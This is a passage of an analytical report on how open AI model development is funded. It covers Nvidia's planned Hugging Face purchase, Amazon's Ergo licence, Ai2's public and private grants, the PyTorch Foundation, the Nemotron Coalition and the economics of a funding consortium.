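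The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which develops open-source software that helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may come to nothing. The Hugging Face deal had not closed by early December 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date.

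If the deal closes, Nvidia will own Hugging Face, which employs the core team of llama.cpp, a program first written to run without Nvidia's chips. The purchase won't necessarily harm llama.cpp, since anyone can still fork it. But even a project that chooses its sponsor carefully usually has no say in who later buys that sponsor. EleutherAI has also taken money from Hugging Face and is in the same position.

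### Amazon's terms for Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters that uses 55 billion of them per token. Amazon had seemed an unlikely source of open models. It had offered its Nova models only through AWS, and in July it had closed its AGI lab and laid people off. Florian Brand told Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, that everyone had thought Nova was dead.

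Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said there was no open-weight model from an American company with Amazon's reputation, "so we decided to plug that hole", according to CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*. Customers had also told Amazon they were worried about relying on Chinese models, which the US government might restrict. A congressional commission had just recommended limits on new uses of these models in sensitive systems, according to News' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). AWS sells access to several Chinese models, so Amazon's new model, Ergo, also gives it an alternative to offer if it has to withdraw them.

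Amazon also has chips to sell. AWS executive Matt Wood told ITPro that Amazon developed Ergo together with its Trainium chips (*AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model*, 2026). On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, Ergo generates about 400 tokens a second on the Trainium3 chip, and a preview version on the new Trainium3SR system reaches up to 2,200. Customers may run Ergo on other companies' chips, but these speeds give them a good reason to use Amazon's. Amazon also protects Bedrock customers against intellectual-property claims over Ergo's output, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

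Ergo's licence is free, and people may modify the model and pass it on if they follow Amazon's acceptable use rules. However, companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue cannot resell it under the free licence. A large bank can run Ergo internally, but a large hosting firm needs a separate agreement with Amazon to offer it in competition with Bedrock. This resale limit would put Ergo on the lowest step of the G7's scale, "Weights Available AI".

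Redis changed its licence in 2024 because cloud providers were profiting from a program they had not paid for. Amazon then backed the fork because it wanted other companies' software to be free for every host. With Ergo, Amazon wants its own model to be free for everyone except its larger competitors, so that they can't profit from it as cloud providers did from Redis.

The resale limit makes it harder for users to leave an expensive host for a cheaper one, which is normally an important protection against high prices. Running Ergo themselves would take a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 1,100 gigabytes, so holding them takes 14 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Renting those around the clock at $2 an hour each costs about $245,000 a year. A small host could afford that and serve Ergo under the free licence, but only until its revenue passed $20 million.

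Lambert and Brand call this a revenue-sharing licence and say such licences are becoming more common. Lambert wants to know whether they bring in enough money for companies to keep using them. If they do, companies would have a more dependable reason to publish weights, but users would have less freedom. Amazon says it plans more models and had gone quiet only because it needed time "to retool", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). One release is too little evidence to judge whether Amazon will persist.

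### Stability AI's support for EleutherAI and LAION

Meta and Amazon were publishing their own models. Stability AI, a London start-up, is closer to a true commercial sponsor, because it helped independent groups whose work it did not sell. It supplied the chips EleutherAI used to train Pythia. It also supported LAION, a German nonprofit that assembled an enormous collection of links to captioned images. Stability had something to gain, since its image generator, Stable Diffusion, had relied on part of LAION's collection for training.

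Stability then ran short of money. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company that June. Neither EleutherAI nor LAION closed. EleutherAI had other funders and no longer tried to build the largest open models, so it could more easily cope with losing computing power. This suggests that a modest research body can survive a sponsor's difficulties, but one halfway through an expensive training run might have fared much worse.

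### Whether another company steps in

Defenders of corporate support can reply that one company's departure matters little if another enters, and events in 2026 support their argument well. While Meta kept Muse Spark closed, users could turn to models from Nvidia and several Chinese ones, and Amazon later released an open-weight model, Ergo. Lambert put Ergo at about 38 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, the best score for an American open-weight model in some time, though below the low 40s of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. He had earlier predicted that fewer and fewer companies would release fully open models near the frontier. Amazon has not made Ergo fully open, so it doesn't contradict this prediction, but he sounded pleasantly surprised that a cloud company had done something so reasonable.

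The theory of complements predicts this kind of replacement. When several good open models are available, releasing another adds little to a company's profits. If a competitor withdraws, a release would add more to the others' profits, and some company may now find it worthwhile. But as more American companies publish models, each gains less from doing so, and some of the newcomers will probably stop.

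Several of the newcomers also depend on the same backer, Nvidia. Lambert's podcast notes link to four recent American releases: Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, and Beam from Reflection. Nvidia built Nemotron and has invested in the developers of two of the others, so if its chip business failed, three of the four would lose a backer at once.

A simple calculation makes the point more exact. Suppose each company has a chance *p* of withdrawing in a given year for reasons of its own, and there is a separate chance *q* of an event that makes them all withdraw, such as a ban on open weights. With *n* companies, the chance that all of them leave is

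*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ.

The table uses *p* = 20% and *q* = 5%, both invented for illustration.

| Number of companies | Chance that all leave within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 5.0% |

Users are much less likely to lose every supplier with five companies than with one, but adding more companies can't reduce the risk below *q*. According to Alliancy, Nvidia warned investors about that risk in its filing on the Hugging Face deal, writing that others are lobbying for laws that could restrict open models.

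A research body that gets most of its money from one company belongs in the first row of the table, even if many companies release open models. New entrants usually release their own models rather than pay a struggling laboratory's staff. The laboratory can still use the weights of those models, as Ai2 used Meta's, but they can't replace the fully open models it would have made.

Corporate releases can even make fundraising harder, because a donor may ask why a nonprofit needs millions of dollars to build a model when Amazon gives away a stronger one. The nonprofit can answer that its models are fully open, but that will persuade a scientist more easily than a business. It may be unable to compete on price, since Ergo costs $4 on Bedrock for a million tokens read and a million written, less than the $5 assumed earlier for running a small specialised model.

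A body with several funders has some protection. Nvidia and the National Science Foundation kept funding Ai2 when its main philanthropic backer reportedly changed course. Without those other funders, Ai2 would have had to find a replacement for that backer before its reserves ran out. The laboratory in the earlier example could last four months after losing half its budget. Meta took 16 months to release another open model after Llama 4, but most users could download another developer's in the meantime.

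## Which funding arrangements limit a sponsor's power

A departing sponsor does the most harm if it also chose the work, owned the results and paid most of the bills. An open research body can negotiate each of these powers separately. The table compares five arrangements, of which companies have tried the first four in AI and the fifth is only a proposal.

| Arrangement | Who decides the work | Who owns the result | If the largest funder leaves |
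|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral foundation (PyTorch) | A board of companies on business matters, the maintainers on technical ones | The foundation manages the project's assets, and anyone may use the code | The project keeps its home but loses the source of most of its code changes |
| Joint public and private grant (Ai2) | Ai2 and its university partners | Ai2 publishes it for everyone | About half of the grant disappears |
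| Contract for one project (Google and Ai2) | Google pays for a particular task, and Ai2 carries it out | Ai2 extends Google's model and will publish the training code | One project shrinks or stops |
| Coalition led by one company (Nvidia) | Mostly Nvidia | Nvidia, which plans to release the model openly | The other members have to find chips |
| Consortium of users (Lambert's proposal) | The members, under rules that nobody has written yet | Everyone, if the members publish the model | It depends on the funder's share |

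### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

Anyone could use or copy PyTorch from its release in 2017, but Meta controlled its direction. In September 2022 Meta transferred the project to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Only control changed and the licence stayed the same, so the transfer is an unusually clean test of whether one company's control discourages others.

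Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and studied how employees of 72 outside companies behaved before and after the move, partly by comparing them with occasional contributors. They also checked their results against TensorFlow, a similar program that Google controls. Participation by the outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's participation rose at first and then fell, so the total number of contributors grew only slightly. The earlier version that Osborne cited had found no net increase.

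Chip makers accounted for the lasting increase in contributions. Companies that only use PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, contributed no more than before. Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what economists call hold-up. A chip maker has to write code that connects its chips to PyTorch, and this code is of little use elsewhere. While Meta was in charge, it could have dropped support for those chips after the maker had written the code. App developers faced less risk because they rely only on the commands that PyTorch offers everyone, which Meta was unlikely to change much.

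The gain was small next to Meta's own contribution. The 72 companies made 7.19% of the changes in the period, and Meta made more than 70%. If a 25% rise in participation also meant 25% more changes, it added

7.19% × 0.25 ≈ 1.8%

to the total. Meta would have cancelled this by cutting its own work by about 2.6%. A sponsor that gives up control also gives up part of its reason to pay, and Yue and Nagle warn that the loss can outweigh what the newcomers bring.

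Meta also kept more practical power than the announcement suggested. It runs its own products on the latest PyTorch code, and in July 2024 its employees were still the only people who could give a change final approval. The board handles business matters, while the original maintainers lead the technical work. If Meta left, the foundation would still have PyTorch's website and code repository, which Osborne lists among the assets it manages, but it would have to replace the people who write most of the code.

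The before-and-after comparison is imprecise because Meta and the Linux Foundation had discussed the move privately for two years, and a few companies probably knew about it by the spring of 2022. Nagle's laboratory also receives money from the Linux Foundation, although he and Yue say the foundation had no role in the analysis. The result is still plausible. An open AI laboratory that wanted help from several competing chip makers should avoid letting any one of them control it, but a neutral board would not by itself raise the money for a training run.

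### Public and private money together

Some projects never had a controlling sponsor. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) uses scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning methods, to study how public and private money can sustain a project run by its own community. Scikit-learn's income has included French public research money, company sponsorship and small donations. No company owns the work, and if one withdraws, the project loses only part of its income. But most of scikit-learn's methods run on an ordinary computer, so its money goes mainly to developers' salaries. A body that trains large language models needs far more money and needs it all at once.

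Ai2's joint grant is the nearest equivalent for large models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NVIDIA partner to support development of open AI models for science*. The NSF's share comes from a programme for research infrastructure, and Nvidia's includes equipment, such as the cluster Ai2 brought online in May 2026. Neither funder formally runs the research. Noah Smith, an Ai2 scientist, leads the project with colleagues at universities in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Washington and Hawaii, and the project has scientific and technical advisory boards.

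If Nvidia left, the grant would fall from $30.4 million a year to $15 million. The loss might be smaller than that, because Ai2 could keep using the chips it already has, unless Nvidia has the right to take them back. Ai2's public page for the project, *NSF OMAI*, gives no terms for a funder leaving early, though the contracts may well contain some.

The public half of the grant is also risky because it depends on the administration's priorities. In 2025 the NSF cancelled hundreds of grants that didn't fit those priorities, according to FedScoop. AI research was one of them, so Ai2 benefited from the same policy that hurt other scientists, but a later administration could reverse that policy.

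Having two funders makes a total loss much less likely but a partial loss more likely. Suppose each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both leave is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, whereas the chance that at least one leaves is

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

A body with mixed funding should plan for losing half its money at some point, and would be safer if it could finish its current model on the other half.

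### Google's contract for a climate model

In November 2026 Google agreed to give Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a single project. Ai2 will turn Google's weather model, NeuralGCM, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. Ai2 plans to add the ocean to the model, make it reliable in a warmer world and publish its training code (Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

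*The Ai2 Climate Emulator* (Watt-Meyer, 2025) describes how Ai2's climate group already wanted to use machine learning to make climate models faster and easier to use, and had built its own model. Google therefore didn't have to push the group into a new field. But Google is paying the group to improve Google's model, which leaves less time for Ai2's own. About a quarter of the support is in credits, which Ai2 will presumably have to spend on Google's cloud.

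The contract leaves Ai2 less exposed than a general subsidy would. If Google cancelled on the first day, Ai2 would lose $6.8 million, which is less than three months of the joint grant. An institute with twenty such contracts could survive losing any one. But it might have trouble paying for the next Olmo. OpenSSL had a similar difficulty, because its consulting customers paid to have their own problems solved and left general upkeep to volunteers.

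A contract can also put a research body in the awkward position of evaluating its funders' work. Ai2 leads a project that compares AI climate models from several groups, including Nvidia and Google Research (Henn (2026), in *Introducing AIMIP*). Both also fund Ai2. All the groups run the same experiment on a shared dataset, which makes favouritism harder to hide, and there is no sign of any. Ai2 would be in a stronger position if someone outside the institute also checked the comparison.

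### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia has gone further and organised a group of companies, the Nemotron Coalition, around its own models. The coalition began on 16 March 2026 with eight members: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia vice president Briski justified it by saying that most organisations cannot afford to build a frontier model alone, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

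The members mainly contribute knowledge and data. Mistral is developing the first base model with Nvidia, which trains it on its own cloud. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, contributes test data from real use. LangChain contributes knowledge of how AI agents use other software, and Sarvam works on Indian languages. The model will be open and will form the basis of Nvidia's Nemotron 4 family, according to NVIDIA (2026).

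Nvidia expects to gain enough from open models to pay for the computing itself, which avoids free-riding because nobody has to collect money from the other members. But whoever pays for the computing can also decide how large the model is and when it appears. Nvidia's announcement ends with a notice that product releases and their timing remain at its "sole discretion" and that nothing in it is a commitment. Such notices are routine and aren't evidence of bad faith, but this one means that outsiders can't hold Nvidia to the announcement, whatever the members' private contracts say.

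The schedule has been uncertain. In August, Nvidia employees said the model could be ready as early as late autumn (The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*). On 1 December, Nvidia said the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. It also announced new partners, including Databricks, Cognition and the security company Veracode. It named only two of the eight founding members, Mistral and Perplexity, as contributors to Nemotron 4, but the list was incomplete, so the others may still be taking part.

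If Nvidia withdrew, the members would keep any weights it had released and what they had learned, but they would need another source of chips for the next model. Mistral, which trains its own models, could perhaps carry on, but a company that had contributed only test data could not.

### The cost of a shared model

Lambert thinks Nvidia's coalition is a first attempt at something that will eventually need many payers. He argues in an Interconnects essay that a consortium is the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier. He expects more companies to depend on such models, while fewer will be able to afford to train one. A company that can't pay for a whole model might pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough others joined.

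Suppose the model costs $1 billion. Ten equal members would pay $100 million each, and fifty would pay $20 million each. If a member that supplies a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others have to multiply their payments by

1 / (1 − *s*)

to replace it.

| Largest member's share | Budget left if it leaves | Increase the others would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (fifty equal members) | $980 million | 2% |
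| 10% (ten equal members) | $900 million | 11% |
| 60% (one dominant member) | $400 million | 150% |

Ten equal members could probably absorb the loss of one. But if one member pays 60% of a $1 billion budget, the other nine pay about $44 million each, and they would have to pay $111 million each if it left. They would therefore have a strong reason to keep that member happy, which is the dependence critics describe. A consortium could prevent this by capping each member's share at, say, 15%, but it would then have to turn away money it might badly need.

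The payments would also rise. The cost of the final training runs of the largest models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. If the cost of the consortium's yearly model grew at the same rate, a one-fiftieth share would rise from $20 million in the first year to $48 million in the second and about $115 million in the third. Some members would surely drop out before then, unless new ones kept joining or the consortium accepted falling further behind the frontier.

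### Why members would want something extra

A company that pays nothing gets the same open model as one that pays $100 million. It has a selfish reason to join only if the model might not exist without its money, or if members get something that others don't. Let *V* be the model's value to the company, *r* the chance that the project fails if the company stays out, *E* the value of the members' extras and *c* the company's share of the cost. Joining is worthwhile when

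*r* × *V* + *E* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is worth $120 million to each company. With ten members, losing one might sink the project half the time, so the first term is $60 million and the extras must be worth at least $40 million to each member. With fifty members, losing one matters less. If *r* is 10%, the first term is $12 million and the extras must be worth at least $8 million to each. In both cases the members together need extras worth at least $400 million, 40% of the model's cost. Adding members doesn't solve the problem in this example. The fifty companies together would gain $6 billion from a $1 billion model, but without the extras each would still prefer to let the others pay.

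Lambert suggests offering consortium members two extras, early access to the model and a way to steer its development, for example by choosing its size. Critics of sponsorship fear this sort of influence. If open models trail closed ones by four months and members get their model three months before everyone else, everyone else will be seven months behind closed models. Members with a say in the design would naturally ask for what their own businesses need. Fifty software companies might never ask for a model that handles te reo Māori better, or for the extra checkpoints that researchers use to study training.

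A consortium can limit these privileges, but then it has less to offer. It would do best to begin with extras that put outsiders at little disadvantage. For example, members' engineers could get help installing the model, training from the people who built it, and a few weeks to test their own software before the launch. As a partial precedent, companies on the PyTorch Foundation's board get early access to features, more visibility, and votes on strategy, according to Osborne. But early access to a software feature is a smaller advantage than early access to a whole model, so it would probably not justify a payment of $100 million.

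The PyTorch study is a little discouraging for Lambert's consortium, because most of its members would be users, and PyTorch's users did not contribute more after Meta gave up control. But those users could be fairly sure that PyTorch would continue whether they helped or not. Companies that depend on open models have no such assurance that new ones will be released, and may value a vote more highly.

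Lambert admits his instinct is that a consortium would fail. Training a model takes a team that concentrates on its own needs and controls every part of the work, and a committee of customers would make conflicting demands. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing on the budget, model size and release date before training starts and leaving the rest to a small team. They would still have to persuade experienced developers to share methods that most companies keep secret.

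No group of companies seems to have agreed to split the cost of training a model since April 2026, although some may be negotiating in private. The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July. Its members share open-source security tools, which companies can contribute one at a time, but it does not pay for a common model. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of others joined it after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack*.

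Three days before the alliance began, 25 companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models. Google and OpenAI supported the letter but did not join the alliance (Shivam, *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*). Signing a letter requires less of a company than contributing work. The letter also urged policymakers to expand access to computing and invest in shared datasets and tests (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). Some of the world's richest companies were asking governments to help pay for common resources that the companies could have funded themselves, much as the theory of free-riding predicts.

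### Terms that protect the recipient

An open body that accepts company money under any of these arrangements can ask for further protection. The strongest is an endowment, a sum that the body invests so that it can live on the returns. Once a company has handed over the money, it can't threaten to withhold next year's payment. For the same reason, few companies would want to give this way. An endowment is also expensive. If a body spends 5% of it a year, it needs 20 times its annual budget:

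| Yearly budget | Endowment needed |
|---|---|
| $3 million (slightly more than EleutherAI spends) | $60 million |
| $30.4 million (Ai2's joint grant) | $608 million |
| $175 million (10,000 rented chips) | $3.5 billion |

Paul Allen announced $125 million for Ai2 in 2018, but it was not an endowment in this sense because Ai2 was to spend it over about three years. If Ai2 had invested the money and spent 5% a year, it would have had $6.25 million annually. That would more than cover the $2.75 million of chip time for training the largest Olmo 3 model, but not the $16.7 million for the whole series and its experiments. Endowments therefore suit bodies with smaller aims. They also work badly if the gift is the sponsor's own shares, because the recipient then loses money whenever the sponsor does.

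Commitments for several years are easier to get, and open AI bodies already have some, including Ai2's five-year grant. They give a laboratory time to plan, but the sponsor's power returns as the end date approaches. A notice period would help. The laboratory in the earlier example, with half its budget from one company, could last only four months after that company left. If the contract required a year's notice, the laboratory would have 16 months from the day it received notice, long enough to finish a model and look for another funder. A rolling commitment, which adds a new year each time one ends, would restore the full term every year.

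A laboratory can avoid depending on one supplier's hardware by keeping its software working on several kinds of chip. This makes it cheaper to leave, so the supplier can't overcharge as much. In the earlier example, moving cost $600,000 and the supplier could overcharge by up to $200,000 a year. If regular testing on other chips cut the cost of moving to $150,000, that limit would fall to $50,000 a year. Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on its annual cost.

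Ai2 has used more than one source of computing power. It said in 2025 that it had trained an earlier 32-billion-parameter OLMo on Google's cloud platform. It has also used a government supercomputer with AMD chips to produce training data. Google engineers later repeated the training of a small Olmo 3 on Google's own chips. Publishing the full recipe probably made this much easier, so full openness also gives some protection against a hardware supplier. But changing cloud providers doesn't always mean changing chips, since most large clouds rent out Nvidia's.

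Funders can also let someone else choose who benefits. In October 2026 Google offered a total of $3 million in cloud credits, along with access to its scientific models, to up to 200 European researchers selected by the European Commission, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*. Google therefore can't reward its friends or exclude its critics, but it still chooses the tools. If all 200 places are filled, the credits will average only $15,000 per researcher.

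The easiest safeguard may be to agree on the terms of release before training begins. A sponsor who decides after seeing the finished model has more to gain by withholding it if it turns out well. Some funders have accepted such terms. The NSF and Nvidia announced from the start that Ai2 would build a fully open set of models. In Ireland, Google's charitable arm is paying for a four-year AI weather project whose director has promised to publish all the readings, designs and code (TechCentral.ie's *Google.org promises €2.25m to AIMSIR Centre and the Climate + Co-Centre*). Public promises like these are weaker than contract terms, but breaking them would be embarrassing.

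An unconditional promise to publish a very capable language model could be reckless, because the model, unlike weather readings, might be harmful. A sensible contract would allow a delay for safety reasons. It should give the decision to people who don't work for the sponsor, because a company that wanted to keep a valuable model for itself could otherwise call it dangerous. They would need time and money to test the model, and the budget has to include both from the start.
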